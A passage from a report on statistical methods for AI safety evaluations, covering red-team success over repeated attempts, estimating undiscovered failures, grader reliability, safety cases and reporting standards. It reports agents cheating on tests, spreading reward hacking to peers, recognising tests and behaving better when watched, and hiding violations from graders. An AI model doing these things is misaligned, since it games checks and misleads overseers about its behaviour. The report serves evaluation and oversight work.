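| 1.4%: GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical misuse benchmark | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.4%: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, easiest to break in the same competition | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

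In Gray Swan's competitions, an attempt is a single message, so a determined person could make 100 in a day. A single attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards succeeds less than 2% of the time, but if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is more than 2%.

The 63% figure again assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the 0.1% success rate exists because one attacker in 1,000 knows a method that always works and the others have no chance. A randomly chosen attacker who makes 1,000 attempts then still has a 0.1% probability of success. If attackers differ in skill but do not learn, the probability is between 0.1% and 63%. If they adjust each attempt based on the last reply, it can be higher than 63%.

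The 2025 evidence suggests that persistence helps attackers a lot. In a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. The Decoder reports that every agent failed at least once, and Towards AI reports that nearly all the failures came within 10 to 100 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of success, 30% of agents would fail within 10 attempts and 97% within 100, so repetition alone could explain most of this. But participants also adapted their attacks, and these totals do not separate the effect of adapting from that of repetition. Zou argues that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security because they omit adaptation.

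Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. Faisal also writes that attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL through planted instructions succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which cannot be right as written, since 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number. If it means that 94.3% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, the success rate per attempt would be only about 17%, assuming the attempts were independent.

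A developer who wants to keep a persistent attacker's chance of success below 1% over 1,000 independent attempts needs a success rate of at most 0.001% per attempt. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 300,000 test attempts with no successes. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 items.

### Counting failures that no team found

Red teams can also try to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, uses the overlap between independent searches. Suppose team A finds 30 distinct ways to break a model, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists (invented numbers). B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B was equally likely to find the failures that A missed, B's 24 are 40% of the total, so there are

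30 × 24 / 12 = 60

failures. The teams found 42 between them, which leaves about 18. For small counts, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, (30 + 1)(24 + 1)/(12 + 1) − 1, which gives about 59.

The teams' lists cannot show whether B really was equally likely to find what A missed. A sensitivity parameter can represent the doubt. Let ω be the odds that B finds a failure A found, divided by the odds that B finds one A missed. A found 18 failures that B did not, and B found 12 that A did not, so the number that neither found is

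ω × 18 × 12 / 12 = 18ω.

If the developer claims that fewer than 40 failures remain, the breakdown value of ω is about 2.2. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) turns limits on ω into an interval for the total that also allows for sampling error. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) develops a similar analysis for more than two lists.

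ω can easily be well above 1. Teams that use the same tools and read the same papers will find the same failures. Even teams with nothing in common will overlap more than the formula assumes if some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 25 easy failures and 200 hard ones, and each of two teams independently has an 80% chance of finding any given easy one and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds 30 failures, and 16.5 are on both lists. Because ω is about 16 instead of 1, the formula gives a total of about 55 failures when there are 225.

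Both of these problems make the estimate too low, so it can support the claim that at least 18 failures remain, but not that only 18 do. Dividing up the work makes the estimate too high, because if A concentrates on biology and B on hacking, their lists will hardly overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a comparable case, in which one program searched a text for citations by label and another searched by name. Writers need only one of the two, so the lists overlapped little and the estimated total was too high.

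*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that models can fit the observed lists equally well and still imply arbitrarily different totals. It advises against publishing any estimate when no assumption about dependence is defensible.

Software inspection, in which several people search the same work for faults, resembles red-teaming. In 1992, researchers began using the overlap between inspectors' findings to estimate how many faults remained, a method called capture-recapture, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared such estimates with the actual number of defects and found that they tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental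 Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, attributed them to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and proposed a correction based on experience.

The method has only recently been applied to AI. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites work that used it to judge how complete a language model's security audit was, treating each angle of review as a separate search. Theodoro's own study estimated how many of an agent's actions were missing from every log. In a live test where the logging software lost records on its own, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs, out of 300 planned. This result depended on a record of the system's final state, a different kind of evidence from the activity logs. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count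 in only 10 of the 277 runs.

Theodoro also simulated hidden dependence. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that did not show in the final state, the share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, though the intervals barely widened. Red teams could easily have the same problem if the failures one team misses are also hard for the other to find. A second team with different methods would probably help more than a larger team with the same methods.

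False findings can also distort the overlap. Snyk (2026), a security company, ran AI reviews of the same code five times with identical instructions. Of 161 findings outside its own reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. With so many one-off findings, capture–recapture would estimate that many flaws remained undiscovered. That estimate would be too high if a large share of those findings were false alarms.

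### What 25 scenarios show about other tasks

The same question applies to untested situations in Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, on which 20 models scored from 0.8% to 62.8%. Running its 25 scenarios more times would not show how well they represent other tasks. Even if Gray Swan had drawn the scenarios at random from all kinds of task, and an agent never cheated in any of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of task types in which the agent cheats would still be 11%.

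Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they are not a random sample. The scenarios may be more tempting than ordinary work, in which case the scores overstate everyday cheating, or they may leave out situations that a particular company will meet. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't leak into training data, but this also makes it harder for a company to judge which is true. The limitation is a general one, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests "someone built".

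We can apply π and q here too. Suppose a company's danger threshold is 2%, a fifth of its tasks are unlike any of the 25 scenarios, and the agent cheats in 0.8% of the rest. The overall cheating rate reaches 2% if the agent cheats in 6.8% of the unfamiliar tasks.

Other experiments have found much higher rates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company whose agents share their work therefore can't rely on a rate measured on agents working alone.

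Rates also vary widely within one field. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found cheating in 37.1% of passes by 22 models on hacking tasks, whereas earlier audits had found it in 3.4% of successful runs and 0.3% of logs. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much the scenarios alone matter. The strictest warning against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. UK AISI and NIST caution that their monitors may have missed some cheating, so even the rates for tested scenarios may be too low.

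A ranking of models may carry over to new tasks better than the rates do, but only if the tasks are similar. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the most resistant to planted instructions.

### One success and no successes

A red team that gets a harmful answer and can reproduce it has shown that the safeguard can fail, however unusual the prompt was. Kaur compares such a finding with a clean result using a ratio of probabilities. If only 1% of reproduced findings would arise from a model that could not produce the harmful answer, a finding is 100 times as probable when the model can produce it. A clean result hardly changes the odds that some method would work, because when successful methods are rare, red teams usually get clean results whether or not one exists.

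A successful attack proves that a model can produce a particular output, but an evaluator needs a further assumption to infer a general ability. A look-up table containing only a dangerous answer to each test prompt would fail every test, yet it couldn't help anyone who asked a new question. If every attack fails, the system could still be like the models in Santos-Grueiro's proof, which behave well whenever they recognise a test and could do anything elsewhere. An evaluator cannot rule out either system from the transcripts alone, although nobody thinks that today's models work exactly like either one.

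The evaluator can still make a clean result more informative by choosing a better test. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign, in which an expert adjusts each prompt to the last reply, as one trial however many prompts it contains. But one such trial can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is nine times as probable from an acceptable model. An evaluator would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence if each succeeded 0.1% of the time on an unsafe model and 0.05% on an acceptable one. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five clean repetitions of it are weaker evidence than one clean run of the better campaign.

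Estimating the 90% requires a positive control, which is a reference model with a known dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A high success rate on the reference model would still overstate how much a clean result shows about the target model if the target's weaknesses were harder to find, or if the target behaved differently because it detected the test.

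## How are several failed assumptions analysed together?

A claim about deployment usually depends on several doubtful assumptions, and it can hold when any one of them fails alone but be false when two fail mildly together. In the earlier invented example, a developer claims that its agent will break its rules in fewer than 1% of real tasks. In 10,000 runs, the agent recognised 4,000 as tests and had no violations in them, and the grader flagged 30 violations in the other 6,000. λ is the violation rate the recognised tasks would have had if the agent had thought them real, divided by the rate in the unrecognised runs. With a perfect grader, the claim fails when λ reaches 3.5.

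Suppose the grader raises no false alarms but catches only a share s of violations. If λ is 2 and the grader catches every violation, the deployment rate is 0.7%. If λ is 1 and the grader catches 70% of violations, the rate is also about 0.7%. If λ is 2 and the grader catches 70%, the rate is 1% and the claim fails.

In a well-known medical dispute, a study linked coffee drinking to cancer. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* found that the link held up under various assumptions about selection bias, but nobody ever replicated it. One possible explanation is that several biases acted together.

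### The breakdown frontier

If the grader catches a share s of violations, the true rate in the unrecognised runs is 0.5%/s. Then

deployment rate = 0.6 × 0.5%/s + 0.4 × λ × 0.5%/s = (0.3% + 0.2% × λ)/s.

Setting this equal to 1% gives

λ = 5s − 1.5.

| Share of violations the grader catches (s) | Breakdown value of λ | Breakdown value with the 95% limit on the violation count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 2.2 |
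| 90% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0 | None: the claim fails at any λ |

In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier call such a line a breakdown frontier and the area on its safe side the robust region. The frontier's slope is the rate at which one assumption trades off against the other, which here is 0.5 of λ for every 10 points of s. Masten and Poirier also calculate a confidence band on the cautious side of the frontier, so that sampling error is unlikely to make the robust region look too large. The last column of the table is based on a simpler version of this method.

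The shape of a frontier shows whether two assumptions interact. Masten and Poirier studied how having been a child soldier affected later wages, and relaxed the assumptions that becoming a soldier was as good as random and that it did not change how people ranked by earnings. For claims about the average effect, the frontier is a straight vertical line because the second assumption makes no difference. For claims about the share of people who gained, both assumptions matter. Weak enough claims about this share held even when both assumptions failed. Some stronger ones could hold if the second assumption failed, but not necessarily if the first did.

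The analysis can include a third assumption in the same way. If the agent silently recognised 2,000 of the 6,000 runs counted as unrecognised, and behaved well in them, the breakdown value of λ when s is 80% falls from 2.5 to 1.1.

λ and s have no common unit, which makes it hard to say which failure is larger. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, measures every failure as the share of the population for which an assumption may not hold. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest effects compatible with the data and those shares. The method works for data that fall into categories and can relax several assumptions at once.

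The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues can illustrate the idea. The estimate that AI raised compliers' success at cell culture by 14.7 points assumes that nobody would use AI only when forbidden to, and that assignment affects success only through use. Take the illustrative danger threshold of 20 points. In a simple recalculation that ignores sampling error, the effect could reach 20 points if assignment itself decided the result for 4.9% of participants, for example because people denied AI worked harder. At most 2.6% of participants could be people who use AI only when forbidden to, since only 2 of the 77 in the AI group never opened the tools. If there were that many, assignment would have to decide the result for only 2.8%. (Sampling error alone already allows an effect above 20 points.)

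Analysts' own choices can also combine. *Minimum Specification Perturbation* (2026) counts how many decisions, such as which background variables to control for, an analyst would have to change to overturn a result. In one example, changing a single decision made the result statistically insignificant. A significant result in the opposite direction appeared only when two decisions changed together, so an analyst who changed them one at a time would have missed the reversal.

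### Probabilistic bias analysis

A frontier shows which combinations of failures would overturn a claim, but not how likely they are. Probabilistic bias analysis tries to add that information. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes a procedure in which researchers decide which biases are likely and use expert knowledge and validation studies to give each one a distribution of plausible sizes. They then draw from those distributions thousands of times, correcting the result each time.

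Suppose the evaluator treats all values of λ from 0 to 3 as equally likely, and does the same for s from 60% to 100%. Varying only one of them cannot overturn the claim, because a λ of 3 gives a deployment rate of 0.9% with a perfect grader, and an s of 60% gives 0.83% with λ at 1. If the evaluator draws both independently, the median rate is 0.75%, 95% of the rates fall between 0.37% and 1.29%, and 19% exceed 1%. Allowing for sampling error in the 30 violations raises the 19% to about 22%.

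For the same ranges, the worst-case bounds are 0.3% and 1.5%. They show that the claim is not established, and they require no assumptions about which values are likely. The simulation is more informative for a decision-maker, but its result depends heavily on the assumed distributions. Raising the upper limit of λ from 3 to 5 would increase the share of draws above 1% from 19% to 50%, with no change in the data. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* calls the method semi-Bayesian because it starts from prior distributions but has no formal model for updating them with the data.

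The method becomes more attractive as the number of parameters grows, because a table of every combination soon becomes unreadable, as *Quantitative bias analysis in practice* points out. Worst-case analysis can also become uninformative when there are many variables. In *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, testing three assumptions separately: that there is no hidden confounding, that the outcome model is correct, and that the people studied resemble those the decision is about. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the slightest change is enough to reverse the decision. In simulations with eight background variables, the score approached 1 for every group of variables as the groups grew, so it no longer distinguished fragile conclusions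 from solid ones.

The smallest change that reverses a decision can also be unrealistic. In a comparison of two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, that change made patients with low blood sugar and high weight very common, which contradicts what doctors know about real patients. Dhawan and colleagues therefore propose drawing changes from a prior distribution based on real data, then reporting how often the changes reverse the decision and the average size of those that do.

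More realistic priors sometimes made the conclusion look less secure. When Dhawan and colleagues varied the expected results of semaglutide for patients over 45, the decision reversed in 3% of draws from a uniform prior but in 67% of draws from a prior based on earlier research. They acknowledge that the result depends on the prior, and leave combinations of different assumptions to future work.

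### Dependence and the order of corrections

The 19% figure also depends on the assumption that λ and s are unrelated. They may well be related, since an agent that is good at recognising tests may also be good at hiding violations from a grader. The share of draws exceeding 1% would be 30% if the highest values of λ always went with the lowest values of s, and zero if they always went with the highest. The evaluator should therefore also vary the strength of the dependence.

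Correcting several biases separately and comparing the results can't replace correcting them together. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, simulated 1,000 datasets based on a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma, with confounding, selection bias and measurement error. The true risk ratio was 0.51, and an analysis that ignored every bias gave about 0.73. Four of the five single corrections left an error of 50% to 60% on the logarithmic scale. The fifth, for errors in recording asthma, made breastfeeding look strongly harmful. Correcting all the biases together left an error of about 5%.

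The analysts in that simulation had the right values for every bias, which real analysts don't have. When Wijesuriya and colleagues analysed the actual study, correcting for the biases jointly gave a slightly stronger effect than correcting for them separately.

Analysts who correct biases in sequence usually start with the last one to occur and work backwards. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables*, following advice from Greenland, says medical researchers should correct misclassification first, then non-response and then confounding. In the agent's case, recognition affects behaviour during the run, a crash may then remove the run, and the grader labels the runs that remain. The evaluator should therefore correct for grader errors first, then for missing runs and then for recognition.

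The order of the corrections makes no difference in the frontier above, because correcting for a grader without false alarms only divides the rate by s. The order matters when the grader raises false alarms. Suppose the grader catches 80% of violations and also flags 0.2% of harmless runs, and λ is 4. Correcting the 0.5% flagged rate for grader errors gives a true rate of 0.38% in unrecognised runs, and applying λ then gives a deployment rate of 0.83%. Applying λ first and correcting for the grader afterwards gives 1.13%, because λ then multiplies the false alarms as if they were violations. When the order of events is unclear, Wijesuriya and colleagues recommend modelling the biases simultaneously.

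### Where plausible values come from

The data under analysis cannot supply values for these parameters, as *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* emphasises, so evaluators need other evidence. For s, the best source is usually a validation sample in which people label some of the same agent's runs. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes how to use such a sample for a similar problem, estimating how common a disease is from unreliable diagnostic codes. Researchers use the validation sample to estimate how likely each code is to be right, then simulate the true diagnosis of every other patient. They repeat this with new draws of the error rates so that the result reflects the uncertainty from the sample's limited size.

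When violations are rare, a small validation sample will contain few of them, so evaluators can insert some into transcripts. Suppose they insert 40 and the grader catches 32. The estimate of s is 80%, but its 95% interval runs from 64% to 91%, so the breakdown value of λ could be between 1.7 and 3.0. Planted violations may also be easier to spot than those an agent tries to conceal, in which case even 64% could be too high.

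Earlier models are another source, particularly for λ, but a new model may differ from all of them. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* suggests that when an estimate comes from other settings, the quantity in the new setting and the average over the other settings should be treated as two separate parameters. An evaluator can do the same by letting a new model's λ vary around the earlier models' average at least as much as the earlier models' values varied among themselves.

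Where no measurements exist, evaluators have to rely on expert judgement. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* asks experts to complete a checklist of possible flaws, then mark a range for each bias on a scale. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of human experts because they lacked the access or time to consult them. They argue that this also makes the estimates reproducible, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models overlook the same problems.

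For hidden confounders, analysts often use a measured variable as a benchmark. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build the benchmark into the analysis by assuming that

unmeasured confounding ≤ k × measured confounding.

The sensitivity parameter k then has a direct meaning: a k of 2 allows hidden confounding twice as strong as the measured kind. (McClean and colleagues call it Γ.)

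They applied this to the effect of smoking in pregnancy on birth weight. Babies of smokers were an estimated 272 grams lighter. The parents' education was the strongest measured confounder, and leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 grams. On these figures alone, hidden confounding would have to be nearly six times as strong as education to explain the whole difference.

However, the 47 grams is an estimate, with a 95% interval from 0 to 118 grams. When McClean and colleagues accounted for sampling error in both the effect and the benchmark, the confidence interval first included zero at a k of about 3. Ignoring the benchmark's error made the result look too robust when k was above 2. When k was below 2, it made the result look slightly too fragile at one end of the interval, because errors in the two estimates can partly cancel.

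The choice of benchmark matters at least as much, because a weak benchmark makes any result look stronger than it is. For example, an AI evaluator could report how well a grader catches crude cheating and treat that as a measure of how well it catches subtle cheating.

### When the model or the attacker responds

The strongest objection to calibration is that AI models and attackers can respond to the test. Attackers abandon methods that a developer has blocked, and developers train models on the failures that evaluators find, whereas a mother's education does not change because an epidemiologist measures it. Future values of λ and s may therefore fall outside the range of past ones.

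This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model commits 100 violations and the grader catches 80 of them. The developer trains the model against the flagged behaviour, which removes 90% of the violations the grader can catch but none of the others. 28 violations remain, and the grader catches 8 of them. The measured number falls by 90% and the true number by 72%, while s falls from 80% to 29%. In the invented case, an s of 29% would overturn the 1% claim even if λ were zero. An evaluator who reused the old 80% would put the breakdown value of λ at 2.5.

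The objection is serious for probabilistic bias analysis, because the distributions usually come from experience. It does not affect the breakdown frontier, which depends only on the current data, the threshold and the statistical model that connects them. The frontier shows what the developer has to argue about the current AI model, for example that the grader catches more than 70% of its violations and that λ is below 2.

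Part of that argument can rest on new evidence, because people can measure the s that applies to the final model by labelling a random sample of transcripts after training has finished. No similar check exists for λ before release, because nobody can observe what the agent would have done if it had believed the recognised tasks were real. A developer who cannot defend any upper limit on λ should drop the claim or support it with other evidence, such as evidence that safeguards work even if the agent misbehaves.

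### From breakdown values to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Barrett and colleagues examined how much confidence such an argument can justify, using part of a safety case about hacking. The claim was that the developer would detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on seven parts. One was that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, and another was that the evidence for this was reliable.

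Barrett and colleagues gave the parts illustrative confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these, which assumes that the parts are independent, gives an overall confidence of 17%. A more cautious method subtracts the total doubt from 100%, where the doubt in each part is 100% minus its confidence. The doubts total 150%, so the overall confidence is zero. To reach 95% by either method, each part would need a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence in a complete safety case "could easily drop very low, even to zero".

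These numbers are low partly because of the methods. The parts are unlikely to be independent, since the same staff and budget may support several of them. Without any assumption about how the parts depend on each other, the overall confidence could be anywhere from zero to 60%, which is the confidence in the weakest part. Both methods also tend to give thorough arguments lower totals, because every added step with any doubt reduces the overall confidence.

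Dividing a joint condition into separate claims lowers confidence further. Suppose a safety case for the invented agent has two sub-claims, that s is at least 70% and that λ is at most 2. Under the distributions used earlier, these have probabilities of 75% and 67%, which multiply to 50%. But the 1% claim held in 81% of the draws. The difference comes from combinations such as an s of 95% and a λ of 3, which violate the second sub-claim but are still in the robust region. A safety case can avoid this loss by using the frontier as a single sub-claim.

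Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method they used, that the absolute numbers deserve little trust and that the method is mainly useful for comparing changes. In Barrett and colleagues' example, resolving a doubt about how quickly monitoring would detect attacks raises the overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about the shutdown procedure raises it only to 20%. Similarly, for the invented agent, human labels showing that s is at least 80% would cut the share of draws above 1% from 19% to about 4%. Evidence that λ is at most 2 would cut it to about 3%, but would be much harder to obtain.

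## How should a sensitivity analysis be reported?

A reader can use a breakdown value only if the report also gives the claim, the danger threshold and the formula that connects them. Drug regulators already have an order for this. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), part of an international guideline, tells planners to start with the question a trial should answer and turn it into an estimand. They then choose a method of estimation, and finally plan a sensitivity analysis for the same estimand. An AI evaluator could adapt that order as follows:

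1. The claim and its estimand: which model, which tasks and what counts as a violation.
2. The danger threshold and the reason for it.
3. Each assumption that connects the test data to the estimand.
4. A sensitivity parameter for each assumption, explained in words. Assumptions without a parameter still belong on the list.
5. The breakdown values, with sampling error included, and any combinations of smaller failures that overturn the claim.
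6. The evidence about which values are plausible.
7. The decision that follows.

The estimand has to specify how to count "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean. The addendum separates these from missing data. A patient who leaves the trial produces missing data, but one who stops taking the drug may still have usable results, which need to be accounted for because patients also stop taking drugs in ordinary practice. Similarly, a run lost to a server failure is missing data, but a run in which the agent refuses the task is not, because the agent will refuse some real tasks too. If a tenth of runs end in refusals, leaving them out raises the violation rate from 0.9% to 1%.

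### A filled-in example

This example of the template uses the invented agent from the last section, but adds some lost runs. The claim is that the agent will break its written rules in fewer than 1% of a company's office tasks, and the company would delay release if the rate reached 1%. The evaluator started 10,200 runs, and 200 crashed. The other 10,000 had the same results as before. There were no violations in the 4,000 runs that the agent recognised as tests, and 30 of the other 6,000 (0.5%) were flagged.

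| Assumption | Parameter | The claim fails, at the 95% limit, when | Evidence (also invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader catches every violation | Share of violations it catches | The share falls to 68% | It caught 55 of 60 planted violations (95% interval 82% to 97%) |
| The agent would have broken the rules equally often on the recognised tasks if it had thought them real | That rate divided by the rate in unrecognised runs (λ) | λ reaches 2.2 | Outside reviewers who had not seen the results chose a range of 0.5 to 2 |
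| Lost runs resemble finished ones | Violations among the 200 lost runs | There are 35 | People read the 150 surviving logs and found one violation |
| The first two assumptions both hold | Share caught, and λ | The grader catches 82% and λ reaches about 1.5 | Both values are within the ranges above |
| The written rules cover every harmful action | None | Not calculated | Two outside experts reviewed the rules |

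The first three rows each treat the other assumptions as exactly true, which makes the claim look safer than it is. The fourth row is a point on the breakdown frontier and matters most here. A summary for readers who skip the table might be:

> The agent broke its rules in 0.5% of the test tasks that it did not recognise as tests, and the company would delay release at 1%. Allowing for sampling error, we cannot claim that the rate in real use is below 1% if the grader catches only 82% of violations and the agent would have broken the rules about 1.5 times as often on the tasks it recognised if it had thought they were real. Both figures are plausible, so the company is not claiming a rate below 1% and will run ten times as many tests before it decides on release.

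More runs would help in this case. With the grader at 82% and λ at 2, the violation rate is 0.85% before sampling error and 1.16% at the 95% limit. Ten times as many runs in the same proportions would lower that limit to about 0.94%. If the rate before sampling error had been above 1%, the company would have needed better evidence about the grader or λ instead.

### What to fix in advance and what to release

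The evaluator should fix the estimand, the threshold, the parameters, their plausible ranges and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. ICH recommends specifying sensitivity analyses in advance and labelling each one in the final report as pre-specified, added while the trial was still blinded, or added after unblinding. Later additions are often useful, since nobody can foresee every problem, but readers need to know that the analyst chose them after seeing the data. ICH also advises changing assumptions in a structured way, because changing several at once can hide which one matters. Analyses that change several together come afterwards, if needed.

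After the test, the evaluator should release the counts, the formula and the human labels, and explain how people selected the runs they labelled. A reader who prefers a danger threshold of 0.8% could then find that the breakdown value of λ falls from 2.2 to 1.4. Releasing the code also matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, in fields that already require authors to share data and code. It also cites a large study in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate.

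### A misleading sentence and a sound one

Suppose a company's logs show twice as many incidents with a new model, with a 95% interval for the ratio from 1.3 to 3.1 (invented numbers). It would be misleading to write, "The E-value was 3.4, so the result is robust." That ignores sampling error and doesn't compare 3.4 with the likely strength of any hidden factor. It would be sound to write, "A hidden factor with risk ratios of 1.9 for both model choice and incidents could make the data compatible with no difference, and scaffolding, which we did not record, may be that strong."

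Recent papers contain versions of the misleading sentence, although the E-value's inventors refused to set a cut-off. *Climate-resilient electric vehicle charging infrastructure for sustainable cities* (2026) says that most researchers consider a result well protected against hidden confounders once its E-value passes 1.2, a threshold that a risk ratio of 1.03 would meet. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) calls robustness high when the E-value for the confidence limit exceeds 2. It reports E-values of 1.96 for the estimate and 2.18 for the lower limit. These cannot both be right for the same result, because the limit is closer to no effect and so must have the smaller E-value. The paper then compares these E-values with the shares of variance that age and body mass index explain, although the two measures have no common scale.

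Other papers do this better. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI driving, reports E-values of 1.16 for the estimate and 1.12 for the confidence limit, and compares them with the associations of measured variables. It also advises caution because, under a second method, a very weak hidden confounder would be enough to remove the effect. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) gives robustness values with and without sampling error. It finds a measured variable whose influence is well above the robustness value, and acknowledges that a hidden variable with similar influence is plausible.

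### What existing standards leave out

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 28-criterion reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. Several criteria cover parts of the template. Under these criteria, developers should state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they set those scores before the test. They should also say whether they checked automated graders against people or other graders, give measures of uncertainty, and report results under alternative test conditions.

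Developers should also state what results would have falsified their conclusion, given the same assumptions. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer would have raised its risk rating if at least three of five warning signs had appeared, such as uplift of 30 percentage points or a red-team success rate of 40%. This condition doesn't test the assumptions themselves, so a developer whose grader misses half of all successful attacks could honestly report that no warning sign appeared. Testing an assumption requires a breakdown value, which varies the assumption while keeping the results fixed.

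The STREAM criterion closest to sensitivity analysis covers forecasts of how much performance might improve with better elicitation in the three to six months after release. A developer who expects a gain of 30% could compare it with the gain needed to reach the danger threshold, but the criterion does not require that comparison. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed evaluation can comply. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the standard is not sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming.

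*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for uplift trials. It recommends that researchers register their plan, name one primary outcome in advance and state each finding for a particular population, task, comparison and period. Guideline 29 calls for checking how results change with the statistical model, the treatment of missing data, participants' compliance and violated assumptions, among other things, but not for reporting how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. Guideline 13 makes the analysis by assigned group primary and treats the effect on compliers as a check on it. But under ICH's definitions, the effect on compliers is a different estimand, so estimating it is a supplementary analysis and doesn't show whether the main result is robust.

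In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one to outside experts. Regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. The paper lists three core assumptions for evaluating existing models, such as adequate elicitation, and seven for forecasts about future models.

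This would make hidden assumptions visible, but it treats each one as either justified or not. Evaluators probably never draw out a model's full ability, so a strict reviewer might reject every safety case, while a lenient reviewer would have no clear standard for deciding which to accept. A breakdown value gives reviewers a narrower question, such as whether better elicitation could double the odds of success. It helps less with the assumption that developers have considered every way a model could cause harm, which has no obvious parameter, so reviewers still have to judge it directly.

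ICH's clinical guidance already includes breakdown values under another name. It describes tipping-point analysis as one way to find how large a departure from the assumptions would change a result's interpretation. ICH also warns that a combination of estimand and method might not be acceptable for decisions if sensitivity analysis cannot investigate these departures comprehensively. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a developer who cannot defend any upper limit on λ. Practice is not fully settled even in medicine. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists topics that still needed clarification six years after ICH finalised this guidance.

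### How developers' reports compare

The most detailed audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report. But for its best-documented test, Opus 4's report at least partly met only 11 of 23 applicable criteria, o3's 11 of 20 and Gemini's 5 of 19.

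None of the three reports met the criteria for example questions, full details of elicitation or falsification conditions. Without the elicitation details, an outsider has little basis for choosing a plausible elicitation gap. The reports also did not always explain how a choice of method could affect the results. For example, OpenAI noted that it had used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, but did not explain the possible effect. In that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1.

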